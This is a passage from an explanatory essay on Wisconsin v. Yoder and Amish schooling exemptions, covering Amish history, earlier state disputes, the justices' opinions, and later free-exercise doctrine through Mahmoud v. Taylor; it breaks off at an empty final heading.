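# Religious exemptions for separatist communities: Wisconsin v. Yoder, the Amish and the future of their children

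## The Amish and their dispute with compulsory schooling

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade, although state law required attendance until age sixteen. It is the best-known American case of a religious exemption, which permits some people not to obey a law that still applies to everyone else. The parents belonged to a separatist community, a group that lives apart from mainstream institutions on principle and raises its children to do the same.

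The case is hard because the parents asked for an exemption that affected their children. A Sikh soldier who gets permission to wear a turban is deciding for himself, but a girl who leaves school at fourteen so that her parents can keep their faith enters adult life with two years less schooling, whether or not she still shares that faith. How much this should worry anyone depends a good deal on who the Amish are and what they were refusing.

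### The Old Order Amish

The Amish are Christians descended from the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Switzerland, who rejected infant baptism and the union of church and state. Many Anabaptists died as martyrs. In the seventeenth century their Mennonite descendants quarrelled over discipline. Jakob Ammann, from whom the Amish take their name, wanted congregations to shun members who strayed, avoiding them socially to bring them back. Hans Reist and the Mennonites who sided with him refused to adopt the practice, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Amish and Mennonites*. In the nineteenth century the more progressive Amish drew close to the Mennonites again. The conservatives, known for their buggies and plain clothes, came to be called the Old Order Amish, and the disputes over schooling mostly involved them.

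The Amish population is growing fast. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the number of horse-and-buggy Amish in North America at 421,200 in June 2026, including children, up 32 percent from 2017. Nearly all of the growth comes from large families whose children mostly stay Amish. Almost 60 percent of the Amish live in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana.

Each Amish church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, governs itself, with no pope or national synod above it. There are now 3,285 districts. Each has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), a set of usually unwritten rules that apply the biblical command to stay separate from the world to clothing, machines, media and leisure. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the Old Order Amish forbid owning a car, television or computer, drawing electricity from public utility lines, joining the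 military, initiating a divorce, and attending high school or college.

Nobody is born a member of the Amish church. The Amish baptise people who are old enough to ask for it, usually as young adults, and at baptism new members vow to obey the Ordnung and accept the church's discipline. A baptised member who breaks the vow and will not repent risks excommunication and shunning, but someone who leaves before baptism has broken no vow. A fourteen-year-old in an Amish household is therefore not yet fully Amish. Both parents and the state had reason to care where children spent their high-school years, because those years fall just before the decision to be baptised.

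The Amish do not reject technology as such, though outsiders often assume they do. Michigan Public (2013) describes a man in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, whose workshop has a propane-powered forklift, hydraulic saws and cordless drills, and who checks his voicemail about four times a day. Unlike their neighbours, the Amish deliberate before they adopt a device. Church leaders consider whether the rules should change, usually after hearing from members, and contentious items such as mobile phones go to a members' meeting. Peaceful Societies, a website hosted by the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, quotes a minister who says such a meeting is held to find out "how new ideas, inventions, or trends will affect us as a people". Twice a year, before communion, the members of each district reaffirm the whole Ordnung.

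But the process often produces no clear verdict, and people simply start using the technology. The Associated Press (2014) found about a dozen Amish teenagers playing softball with their phones lying on the benches. When asked whether the church approved, one girl laughed and said, "They don't really say it's OK, no."

### Why the quarrel was about school

For a long time the Amish had no quarrel with public schools. Until about the 1950s, most of their children attended one through eighth grade, typically a one-room schoolhouse where a single teacher taught a few dozen pupils of all ages. Where the Amish had settled densely, such a school was hardly an outside institution. In *The Nature of the Wall*, Fleming (1989), a lawyer who grew up among Amish and Mennonites in Johnson County, Iowa, recalls that the farmers on the rural school boards there were Mennonites, as were most of her grade-school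 teachers. The Mennonite women among these teachers wore the traditional head covering.

Two reforms ended this. The first was consolidation, in which states merged small rural districts into large ones, with a broader curriculum and a bus ride to town. Iowa reorganised its districts under a 1953 law, and about fifteen years later its one-room public schools were gone. The second reform kept children in school longer. Iowa's first attendance law, in 1902, covered ages seven to fourteen, and by 1949 Pennsylvania's covered eight to seventeen. Consolidation changed who Amish children spent the school day with, and the higher leaving age added high school, which the Ordnung ruled out.

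The Amish bishops of Pennsylvania put their position in writing for a court case, and the Superior Court of Pennsylvania quoted it in *Commonwealth v. Beiler* (1951). The bishops wrote that children should learn "to read, to write and to cipher", and that they had learned enough by the end of eighth grade, at about fourteen. After that, the bishops held, keeping children at home under their parents' influence safeguarded their training and their faith.

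### The clashes before 1972

The bishops wrote for the case of two fathers, Samuel and Levi Beiler, each with a fourteen-year-old who had finished eighth grade. Pennsylvania's lawyers pointed out that the old Dutch confession on which the Amish relied warned only against men educated in universities and did not mention high school. The judges refused to consider this argument, holding that courts must take a church's doctrine from the people whom the church authorises to state it. The fathers still lost, because the judges held that parents had no constitutional right to deprive their children of an education and that a democracy's survival depended on educated citizens.

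Pennsylvania law allowed fourteen-year-olds who had finished elementary school to leave for farm work or domestic service if they got a permit, but officials decided who needed one. The state refused a permit in January 1954 because an older son was available for the work, according to the record in *Commonwealth v. Smoker*, another Amish father's appeal to the Superior Court of Pennsylvania. The state and the Amish reached a settlement in 1955. According to Citizendium's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the state agreed to count training on the family farm as vocational education, provided that the Amish kept records and the children spent a few hours a week in a class. The teachers, often the parents, needed no certificate. Some other states copied the plan.

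Where officials made no such offer, parents tended to defy them. In Wayne County, Ohio, a court ordered three Amish teenagers into a children's home to make them attend ninth grade. Their parents instead took them to a settlement in Pennsylvania and, as Time's *Caesar & God* reported, stood trial for contempt.

The Iowa dispute began when a school district broke a promise to the Amish. The Amish near Hazleton, in Buchanan County, had responded to school consolidation in 1947 by opening two private one-room schools and paying certified teachers themselves. In 1961 the larger Oelwein district proposed a merger with Hazleton's, and Hazleton's voters were evenly divided. Harrington reports in *Amish school crisis captured the world’s attention in 1965* that Oelwein's superintendent promised the Amish that the public system would lease their two schoolhouses, pay the teachers and allow a curriculum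 that met Amish standards. The Amish voted as a bloc for the merger and decided the result, which alienated many of their neighbours. The Oelwein board then declared the arrangement temporary and opposed any compromise on the curriculum.

By 1965 the teachers in the two schools had no certificates, which broke Iowa law. According to Peaceful Societies (2015), a later superintendent, Arthur Sensor, set out with a school bus on Friday 19 November to collect the children. At farm after farm the parents said that the children were not there. At one of the schools, 17 carloads of reporters and sightseers were waiting. The officials lined the pupils up behind the county sheriff and had begun walking them to the bus when someone shouted "run" in German. The children went over and under a barbed-wire fence, across a cornfield and into the woods. The officials caught two, a boy of thirteen and a girl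 of six, and gave them back. After lunch, when the press and the parents had gone, the officials returned and took the pupils to Hazleton without resistance. On Monday they tried again, but gave up after finding mothers clutching their children and a boy who screamed and held on to his desk while the truant officer tried to pry him loose.

A press photograph of the running children was seen around the world. Evans (2021) reports in *The Amish have some lessons for us* that within days Iowa's governor, Harold Hughes, ordered officials to stop trying to move Amish children into state-approved schools. At 94, Sensor told the *Des Moines Register* that he would resign if he had the choice again.

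The Iowa dispute was about a different issue from *Yoder*, although people often tell it as a prelude to that case. Iowa required attendance only until a child finished eighth grade or turned sixteen, whichever came first, so the state was not making anyone in Hazleton go to high school. Fleming thinks the parents objected mainly to sending their children out of the community to a school in town, rather than to the certification of teachers, since certified teachers had taught Amish children in the old public schools for decades. That seems right, given that the same families had once hired certified teachers themselves.

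The Kansas dispute was about high school. Until 1965, the state's attendance law exempted children who had completed eighth grade. The legislature then removed that exemption, and every child had to attend until sixteen. LeRoy Garber's daughter Sharon, who was fifteen, had finished eighth grade the year before and was earning high grades in correspondence courses from a school in Chicago. That October, ten days after the county served her father with a truancy notice, she also enrolled in a new Amish school. An Amish farmer with eight grades of schooling taught there one morning a week. On the other four days, the pupils studied for an hour and did five hours of practical work at home, and wrote a report on it.

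A trial court convicted Garber and fined him five dollars. The Supreme Court of Kansas upheld the conviction in *State v. Garber* (1966). The judges classed both the correspondence course and the Amish school as home instruction, which Kansas law had not accepted since 1903. They dealt briefly with religious freedom, reasoning that the Garbers could still believe and worship as they liked and that how long a child should attend school was "not a religious" question. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Garber's case in *Garber v. Kansas* (1967). Three justices favoured hearing it, one short of the number needed.

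Sharon Garber's timetable closely resembled one that Pennsylvania had been accepting as vocational education for ten years, but her own state treated her father as an offender for it. The Amish depended on what local officials would tolerate.

### The defence of people who will not sue

The Amish were badly placed to change this themselves, because they do not believe in settling disputes in court, take the instruction to turn the other cheek literally, and employ no lobbyists, so outsiders acted for them. William Lindholm, a Lutheran pastor, had followed the events in Iowa. In 1967 he and others founded the National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom during a University of Chicago conference on state regulation of private schools. The committee describes its members as non-Amish professors, lawyers, clergy and other citizens of many faiths. It filed a brief in support of Garber that same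 year.

The committee's next chance came in 1968, when the school board of New Glarus, Wisconsin, charged three Amish fathers with violating the attendance law (Johnson-Weiner, *Yoder in the 21st Century*). One of them, Adin Yutzy, had moved there from Iowa to get away from the school controversy. The committee took up their defence and engaged William Ball, a lawyer who specialised in church and state, to argue the case.

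One can be uneasy about this arrangement, because people with their own views about religious liberty chose the cases and framed the arguments for a community that would not have gone to court on its own. But the fathers were already defendants, and their alternatives were to pay the fine, go to jail or move again.

### Exemptions and strict scrutiny

A general law binds everyone within its scope without singling anyone out. The Kansas statute, for instance, covered every parent of a child between seven and sixteen. Someone who objects to such a law may want it repealed, or may want an exemption that leaves it binding on everyone else. The Wisconsin fathers wanted an exemption, and the Supreme Court gave them one. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote, in a line that Oyez Oyez Oh Yay quotes, that "nothing we hold is intended to undermine the general applicability" of the attendance law.

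Exemptions can come from legislatures or from constitutions, and Iowa's legislature wrote one in 1967. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Religious groups exempted from school standards*, a congregation can apply if its denomination had been established in the state for at least ten years by July 1967 and its principles differ substantially from the state's educational goals. The exemption is still in use. The Iowa State Board of Education's *Religious Groups Exempt from School Standards* (2024) lists 85 schools, with 1,913 pupils, whose exemptions were up for renewal. Six of those schools, all Amish, are in the Oelwein district, which once sent a bus to take Amish children to public school.

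But a legislature can repeal an exemption it has granted. The Kansas proviso had protected the Amish without mentioning them, and Garber faced prosecution within months of its removal. An exemption that a constitution requires is more secure, because no ordinary statute can cancel it. A court grants this kind of exemption after finding that a law, however sound in general, violates the rights of the particular people before it. In the United States, the right is usually free exercise, the First Amendment right to practise a religion.

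Courts have needed a test for when that right should win. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court adopted a demanding one, which lawyers call strict scrutiny. The believer must first show that the law burdens a sincere religious practice, meaning that it pressures them to act against their religion. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it. Suppose a city bans open flames in public buildings, and a church lights candles at Easter. Preventing fires is a compelling interest, but if an extinguisher and a fire warden would prevent them just as well, the city must let the church light its candles.

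The Kansas judges did not reach that second step because they found no infringement of religious freedom. The state therefore did not have to explain why a year of high school mattered so much for Sharon Garber. The judges' opinion does not cite *Sherbert*, which was then three years old.

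## What the Supreme Court decided in Wisconsin v. Yoder

Wisconsin's attendance law let children attend public or private school, but the three fathers charged in New Glarus, Green County, had enrolled their children in neither after eighth grade. Middle Tennessee State University's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* lists the children as Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy, fourteen. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy belonged to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. The county court convicted all three men and fined them five dollars each.

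At trial, the defence presented evidence about the whole Amish way of life. One of its experts was John Hostetler, who had written the study *Amish Society*. In *State v. Yoder*, the state's chief justice, Hallows (1971), later summarised his testimony that the Amish tie salvation to living apart from the world, and that high school would take children away in the years when they begin to take on adult responsibilities. According to Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, an expert also told the court that the clash between the school's values and those of the church would harm the children psychologically.

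Wisconsin contested very little of this. Its lawyers agreed to treat the fathers' sincerity as proven and did not challenge the experts' evidence on the value of schooling. The county judge found that the law interfered with the fathers' religious freedom but upheld it as a reasonable use of state power. The fathers lost their first appeal, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court then reversed their convictions. The state took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

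Much of the reasoning that made the case famous was already in Hallows's opinion for the Wisconsin court. He held that compulsory education was not in itself a compelling interest, and that the state had to show a need to enforce its law without exception. Hallows thought an exception for the Amish would do almost no harm. Green County might lose a few dollars in state aid, and impostors would be easy to spot because the Amish are so distinctive. Kansas had written an exemption into its statute in 1968, two years after its judges ruled against LeRoy Garber. Hallows took this as evidence that a state could pursue its educational goals by other means.

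He dealt briefly with children who might later leave, writing that the state could not force a worldly education on every Amish child to confer "a dubious benefit on the few who might later reject their religion". A child who reaches the age of judgment can choose a religion, he wrote, and until then the state should not impose schooling that could influence or destroy that choice. A critic could reply that withholding schooling may also influence or destroy it.

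### The precedents

The Supreme Court had not always been receptive to such claims. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1878), it upheld a Mormon's conviction for bigamy, reasoning that Congress could regulate conduct but not religious opinions. *The "Compulsory School Attendance" Case* (Buchicchio, 1973) traces how the justices gradually abandoned this distinction and began to weigh the believer's interest against the state's.

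*Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) made the weighing much more favourable to believers. A Seventh-day Adventist textile worker had lost her job because she would not work on Saturdays, her Sabbath, and South Carolina refused her unemployment benefits. The Court ruled for her under the test now called strict scrutiny. In *Yoder*, judges at both levels followed *Sherbert* by asking how much an exemption for the Amish would damage the purpose of compulsory schooling, rather than whether such schooling in general serves an important purpose, which it plainly does. *The Accommodation Regime*, a textbook chapter that reprints much of the Supreme Court's opinions, notes that the question about the exemption is harder for a government to answer, and that courts which still use a *Sherbert*-type test now routinely ask it.

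*Yoder* also went further than *Sherbert*, because Wisconsin was enforcing a criminal penalty, whereas South Carolina had only withheld a benefit. Buchicchio calls *Yoder* the first case in which the Court clearly made an exception to an otherwise valid law for a religious minority, though *Sherbert* was arguably first.

Two older cases established that parents have a constitutional right to direct their children's education. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923) the Court overturned a ban on teaching young children in foreign languages, and in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) it struck down a statute that required all children to attend public schools. But *Pierce* protected a choice between schools and did not establish that a parent could keep a fourteen-year-old out of school altogether, so the fathers also needed *Sherbert*.

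Wisconsin's best precedent was *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). A Jehovah's Witness had let her nine-year-old niece sell religious magazines on a street corner in the evening, which broke a child labour law. Both regarded the girl as an ordained minister doing her religious duty. The Court upheld the aunt's conviction because the state may restrict parents and guardians to protect a child's well-being, even when they act from religious conviction.

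If *Prince* governed, the fathers would probably lose. Hallows set it aside as a case about public safety. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, distinguished it by pointing out that nobody had shown any harm to the physical or mental health of the Amish children. That distinction holds only if "harm" means something like illness, danger or trauma. Someone who counts a lost career as a harm to a child will find *Prince* more relevant than Burger did.

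### Burger's reasoning

Seven justices took part because two new members had not yet joined the Court when the case was argued. Six ruled for all three fathers, and Burger wrote the opinion.

Chief Justice Burger accepted that providing public schools is among the most important things a state does, and that states may set reasonable rules for how long basic education lasts. But, relying on *Pierce*, he wrote that parents also have a long-recognised interest in their children's religious upbringing. Only state interests "of the highest order and those not otherwise served" could outweigh a legitimate claim to free exercise.

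Burger then asked whether the fathers' objection was religious. He compared them with Henry David Thoreau, the nineteenth-century writer who rejected his society's values and went to live alone beside Walden Pond. Burger wrote that Thoreau's choice was philosophical and personal, and that the religion clauses of the First Amendment do not protect such a choice. The encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)* points out that the Amish would also have lost if they had merely rejected the values of the majority. They won on this point because an organised group shared their conviction, it governed their daily life, and they drew it from Paul's instruction to the Romans not to conform to the world. Burger worried that little would be left of the law if everyone could set personal standards of conduct on matters where society has important interests.

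The burden on the fathers was easy to establish because Wisconsin threatened them with criminal punishment unless they did something their religion forbade. Burger also found what he called an objective danger, one that did not depend on what the fathers felt. High school attendance threatened to undermine the Amish community, whose members would have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant. The state replied that its law applied to everyone and did not single out any religion, but Burger held that a rule neutral on its face can still unduly burden religion. The Court largely gave up that position in 1990.

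Wisconsin argued that Amish children should stay in school until sixteen because citizens need some education to take part in a democracy and individuals need it to support themselves. Burger accepted both points but concluded that one or two more years of classroom instruction would add little for children preparing for Amish life. They already had eight years of reading, writing and arithmetic. After that they learned farming and household work from adults, which Burger called a "long-established program of informal vocational education".

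Burger wrote that a year or two of high school might be necessary to prepare a child for modern life, but that it was "quite another" matter if the goal was preparation for life in a separated farming community. If we judge schooling by its use to an Amish farmer, high school will look unnecessary. But the state said nobody could know yet whether these children would spend their lives in that community.

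Wisconsin argued that some children would leave the church and find themselves ill-equipped for life outside it. Burger recognized the problem but put the burden of proof on the state, and he called its argument "highly speculative". The record contained no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and nothing to show that those who left would become burdens on society. He expected employers to value people who were reliable and used to hard work.

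Chief Justice Burger cited the Amish's own record as citizens. They had supported themselves and obeyed the law in America for more than two hundred years, and they refused public welfare. He compared them to the "sturdy yeoman", the independent small farmer whom Thomas Jefferson regarded as the ideal citizen of a democracy.

Burger also kept the exemption narrow. The fathers had shown that their faith was centuries old, that their way of life was inseparable from it, and that they had a working alternative to the schooling they refused. Burger thought that probably few other religious groups could show as much, and he said that a group with a newly discovered theory of child-rearing could not rely on the decision.

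### The concurring justices

The justices who signed the two short concurrences also joined Burger's opinion. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice William Brennan, wrote that the case did not involve an Amish child who wanted to attend high school, and that nothing in the record suggested these children's beliefs differed from their parents'.

Justice Byron White, in an opinion that Brennan and Stewart joined, called the question "close". He wrote that it would have been "a very different case" if the parents had refused all schooling or every educational standard the state might set. He sided with the parents because the children had attended school for eight years, had learned to read and write, and were departing only slightly from what the law required.

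White also described the state's interest differently from Burger, who had mostly asked whether young people who left the Amish would end up dependent on others. Some of them, White wrote, "may wish to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers, or historians", and would need formal training to do so. He thought a state could legitimately try to prepare children for a life they might later choose, or at least give them an alternative to the one they grew up with.

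By that standard, Burger's reply about employers and hard work answers little. A young man who leaves his church and finds steady work as a carpenter is no burden on anyone, but he may still have wanted to be a historian. White sided with the fathers because Wisconsin had not proved that a child who left school after eighth grade would be "intellectually stultified" or unable to pick up academic skills later. Better evidence could have changed his judgement.

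The two opinions also conflict on a matter of fact. Burger found no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, while White wrote that the record contained evidence of many children deserting the faith when they came of age. White joined Burger's opinion without explaining the discrepancy, and Brennan and Stewart joined both opinions. So three of the six justices in the majority endorsed the view that many Amish children leave, that the state may properly prepare them for it, and that the case was close. The seventh justice sided with Jonas Yoder but not with the other two fathers. If those three had gone the other way, Yoder would still have won by four votes to three, but the other two fathers would have lost.

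### Douglas's partial dissent

Justice William O. Douglas agreed that high school conflicted with the Amish religion, but he objected that the majority treated the dispute as one between the parents and the state and left out the children. He argued that exempting the parents inevitably imposes "the parents' notions of religious duty upon their children". If a child is mature enough to disagree, he reasoned, a court violates the child's rights by granting the exemption without finding out what the child thinks. He believed the court should do this during the lawsuit because the child had no other effective forum.

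Douglas relied on precedents from other kinds of dispute. In *Tinker v. Des Moines School District* (1969), the Court had protected pupils of thirteen, fifteen and sixteen who wore armbands to school to protest against the Vietnam War. In *Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), it had ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag against their religion. Douglas reasoned that if a thirteen-year-old has a right to protest against a war, a fourteen-year-old should have some say about her own education. But Buss (1999) observes in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* that most of the Court's bold statements about children's rights come from cases in which parents and children were on the same side. The *Tinker* parents, for example, shared their children's opposition to the war. Douglas wanted to extend precedents that protected children against the state to a child's disagreement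 with her parents.

Douglas also stated more plainly than Burger what a child stood to lose. He wrote that a boy might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and would have to break with the Amish tradition to do it. He thought the decision put the child's future at risk, not the parents'.

Douglas dissented only in part. Frieda Yoder had testified at the trial that high school was against her own religious beliefs, so he joined the majority in ruling for her father. Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy had not testified, and he dissented in their fathers' cases because nobody had asked the two children what they wanted.

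In the last part of his opinion, which had little to do with children, Douglas called the law-abiding record of the Amish "quite irrelevant", because the criminal records of a faith's members don't determine whether it is a religion. He wasn't sure how his own Presbyterians would do on such a test. He also rejected the contrast with Thoreau, because the Court had already treated some deeply held convictions as religious in cases about conscientious objectors to military service, even when those convictions did not rest on orthodox belief in God.

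The majority replied that the children's wishes were not at issue. Wisconsin had prosecuted the fathers, so the fathers' rights determined whether it could punish them. Burger expressly left undecided the "grave questions of religious freedom" that would arise if the state tried to help a child attend high school against her parents' wishes. He added that parents who choose a church school do not usually consult their fourteen-year-olds about it either.

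The technical point is sound, because a court normally decides the case in front of it. But as Douglas noted, the fathers' motion to dismiss the charges relied on their children's religious liberty as well as their own. The comparison with church schools is also weaker than it looks. A girl whose parents make her attend a Catholic high school still studies algebra and can earn a diploma, so she keeps most of the options that Douglas feared Amish children would lose.

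Stewart's point that nothing in the record showed any disagreement is even weaker. Two of the three children never testified, so the lack of recorded disagreement is very weak evidence of what they thought.

### A good reputation and two years of school

Douglas was right that the Amish record has no bearing on whether their beliefs are religious. But Burger was entitled to use it against Wisconsin's claim that people need ten years of schooling to support themselves and behave as good citizens. Thousands of law-abiding, self-supporting adults with eight years of schooling are evidence against that claim.

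Burger's evidence concerned adults who had stayed Amish and had land, relatives and a congregation around them, but the state was worried about those who would leave and have none of this. A community can prosper for two centuries and still prepare its leavers badly, so the success of the Amish did not show that their leavers were well prepared. Burger had no good evidence that they were well or badly prepared, and the fathers won because the burden of proof lay with Wisconsin.

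There is also a problem of fairness. The textbook chapter raises the questions of whether this kind of reasoning invites judges to favour religions they like, and what would have happened to a group that most people call a cult. Burger clearly admired the Amish. A sect whose members took welfare, or whose farms were failing, might hold equally sincere beliefs and suffer just as much from compulsory schooling, but it would have a much harder time in front of a judge looking for self-reliant farmers.

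The argument that little was at stake has a different weakness: it seems at first to contradict another of Burger's claims. He held that two more years of school would add little to the children's education, but also that those two years threatened the survival of the Amish community.

Two more years of school could matter little academically and still threaten the Amish community, mainly because of the children's age and the people they would meet. A fifteen-year-old who spends her days among outsiders who prize competition and worldly success may drift away from her church without learning much in class. But this argument also gives some support to the state's case. Justices White and Douglas thought that meeting other people and seeing how they live was a large part of what a child should get before settling on a way of life. If high school makes leaving easier to imagine, the parents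 object to it for nearly the same reason the state requires it.

The two years are also a slightly misleading measure. Wisconsin required attendance only until sixteen, so a child could obey the law and still leave without a diploma. As White stressed, this makes the gap between the law and Amish practice small. But most sixteen-year-olds who have reached tenth grade can simply stay in school. Someone who stopped at fourteen and later wants to be a physicist has to make up all of high school, probably while earning a living and with no help from home.

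### What Frieda Yoder's answers could show

Douglas wanted the children to be asked for their views. Emily Buss, a law professor who had represented children in court, agrees with him that the decision neglects the children's rights but thinks his remedy is "worse than the disease". Her best evidence is the transcript of Frieda's testimony.

Frieda testified in open court, in front of her family's minister, who had already told the court why she must not go to high school. The lawyers asked her sixteen questions, most of them leading, and she answered "Yes" to thirteen. Her father's lawyer asked whether she believed in the Amish religion, whether she wanted to live in the Amish way, and whether high school would be against her religious belief. The state's lawyer got her to confirm that religion was her only reason for staying away. When asked whether she had passed all her elementary grades,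 she said no, and then gave her longest answer, "All except one," before the lawyer moved on to her diploma.

Douglas relied on this testimony to decide that one father deserved his exemption and the other two did not. Frieda's answers are almost no evidence of her real views, because a girl who secretly longed to go to high school would very likely have given the same ones. Buss grants that Frieda may have fervently believed everything she said.

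Buss then supposes that Frieda did want to go. If she says so, she damages her standing with her family and community. The state might then act on her wish, and she would have to leave for school every morning from a home where her parents think she is endangering her soul. Or it might do nothing, and she would have taken the risk for nothing. If she lies to avoid this, officials have made her publicly profess something she does not believe, which Buss regards as a worse injury than keeping her doubts to herself. Even asking a child may harm her by suggesting that she and her parents are on different sides, when she may never have thought so.

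Buss tentatively thinks children should have religious rights of their own. Her model is the procedure the Court required in *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979), under which a minor who wants an abortion can go to a judge without her parents' knowledge and show that she is mature enough to decide. Buss would let a child with a religious claim come forward in the same way, with a free lawyer and no need for an adult to sue on her behalf. She thinks the state should leave a child alone until the child comes forward.

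She admits that this would miss some children with genuine claims, but she accepts this because a young person can nurture a religious belief in private and act on it as an adult, whereas a pregnancy can't be postponed.

That argument is less persuasive about school than about faith. Frieda could have kept any religious doubts private until she was twenty-one, but by then she could not have gone back to being an ordinary ninth-grader. People can make up missed schooling later, but it gets harder the longer they wait. Buss's proposal also relies on a fourteen-year-old to take the initiative. An Amish child would need a great deal of it, because her church disapproves of settling disputes in court. Even Frieda's father depended on outsiders who offered to take up his defence.

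Buss's criticism of Douglas still holds. A few leading questions in a crowded courtroom cannot show what a girl like Frieda wants. A private conversation with a kind and patient judge would remove some of the pressure, but Frieda still could not have told the judge what she would have wanted after a year or two of high school.

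## The legal test for religious exemptions since Yoder

Chief Justice Burger meant exemptions like the one in *Yoder* to be hard to win, but believers have been asking courts for them ever since. The outcome depends mainly on whether the law burdens their religion in a way that courts recognise, whether the state could reach its aim by other means, and whether the exemption would leave anyone else worse off. The Amish fathers had a strong case on all three points in 1972. Wisconsin had punished them for following their faith, it could not show that farm training was a poor substitute for another year or two of school, and no outsider was visibly worse off. Most later claimants, including Amish ones, have had weaker cases.

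### What counts as a burden

For eighteen years after *Yoder*, courts were supposed to apply strict scrutiny when believers could show that a law pressured them to act against their religion. *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) ended that requirement for most laws. Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon, which dismissed them for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon then refused them unemployment benefits. The Sabbath-keeping textile worker in *Sherbert* had won a similar dispute, but her refusal to work on Saturdays was legal, whereas Oregon had made it a crime for anyone to possess peyote.

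Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, held that a neutral and generally applicable law binds believers even if it forbids something their religion requires. Such a law neither targets religion nor excuses comparable secular conduct. It has to pass only rational basis review, in which courts check whether the legislature chose a reasonable means to a legitimate end, and nearly every law passes. Scalia warned that applying strict scrutiny to all such laws would lead to exemptions from "civic obligations of almost every conceivable kind", including compulsory vaccination. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), a case about vaccination in Amish schools, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit quoted this passage and his remark that such a system "would be courting anarchy".

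Oregon burdened Smith and Black's religious practice about as directly as a state can, by treating an act of worship as a crime, but the directness of the burden made no difference under the new rule.

*Yoder* was an awkward precedent for Scalia, because Wisconsin's attendance law was as neutral and general as Oregon's drug law. He didn't overrule it. He wrote that the Court had made exceptions to such laws only in "hybrid" situations, where free exercise came together with another constitutional right. In *Yoder*, that was the right of parents to direct their children's upbringing. Burger had relied on both rights, but he never said that the fathers needed both, and he had rejected Wisconsin's argument that a neutral law cannot violate free exercise.

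Justice David Souter pointed out a logical problem with the hybrid theory in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993). If believers only have to show that a second right is involved, almost all of them can, and Smith himself could have invoked free speech and association for his ceremony. If the second right must be strong enough to win alone, the religious claim adds nothing. Lower courts never agreed on what to do with the theory. The Second Circuit declines to treat it as a reason for stricter review, and several other appeals courts read *Yoder* as limited to its facts.

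Congress disliked *Smith* too, and in 1993 it passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which only three senators opposed. The Act names *Sherbert* and *Yoder* as the cases whose test it restores. Under it, courts must apply strict scrutiny whenever the government substantially burdens a person's religious exercise. But in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) the Court held that Congress had no power to impose this test on the states, so the Act now binds only the federal government. In 2000 Congress passed a narrower statute, the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act (RLUIPA). It binds state and local officials, but only in disputes over land use and people in prisons and similar institutions.

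As a result, the legal test depends on which government an Amish family is challenging and what kind of law is involved. The family can get strict scrutiny against a federal agency or a county's land-use rules. Against a state's school law, they can get it only if the state has a similar statute or a more protective constitution of its own, or if they can show that *Smith* does not govern their case.

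A religious claimant can get around *Smith* without relying on *Yoder* by showing that a law is not generally applicable. A law fails that test if it treats religious conduct worse than secular conduct that threatens the same public interest, or if it lets officials decide case by case whose reasons deserve an exception. In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the city had stopped referring foster children to a Catholic agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The agency won because the city's standard contract let a commissioner grant exceptions, regardless of whether a commissioner had ever done so. A legislature that wants to avoid religious exemptions therefore has to be careful about allowing other exceptions.

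### How Mahmoud revived Yoder

Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons, starting before kindergarten. According to the Cato Institute's essay *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the schools first told parents that they would get notice and could have their children read something else. The school board confirmed this policy in March 2023 and then reversed it. Muslim and Christian parents sued and won six to three in the Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025).

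Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, denied that *Yoder* was a special rule for the Amish. In his reading, the trouble with Wisconsin's law was that high school would have substantially interfered with the children's religious development and posed what Burger called "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs their parents wanted to pass on. Alito held that a burden "of the same character" triggers strict scrutiny even if the law is neutral and generally applicable. He thought the storybooks imposed such a burden because they presented one side of a moral dispute as correct to small children, who tend to believe their teachers. The board argued that it could not manage so many opt-outs, but it already allowed them for sex education, and the majority rejected the argument.

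Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that hearing a story at school was nothing like the burden in *Yoder*. In her reading, Wisconsin had compelled Amish parents, under threat of criminal punishment, to do something their religion forbade, and this endangered the survival of their community. Religion News Service quotes her view that "simply being exposed to beliefs contrary to your own" does not violate anyone's free exercise. She also predicted chaos if schools had to give notice of every lesson that might offend some parent's religion.

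Both readings have support in what Burger wrote. He worried about the influence of high school on Amish teenagers, as Alito says, but he gave that worry legal weight only for a group with centuries of history and a way of life bound up with its belief. Alito kept Burger's account of the harm but dropped most of those conditions. In fairness to Alito, the Maryland parents were asking for much less than the Amish, who took their children out of school for good, because the Maryland children would stay in school and miss only a few stories.

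The Court has already applied the new rule beyond lessons. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), it sided with parents, at a preliminary stage, against policies that allegedly stopped schools from telling them about their child's gender transition at school without the child's consent. So a state now burdens religion in the *Yoder* sense if its schools seriously interfere with how parents shape their children's faith. Heavier burdens of other kinds may still get only rational basis review.

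### Whether the state could reach its aim another way

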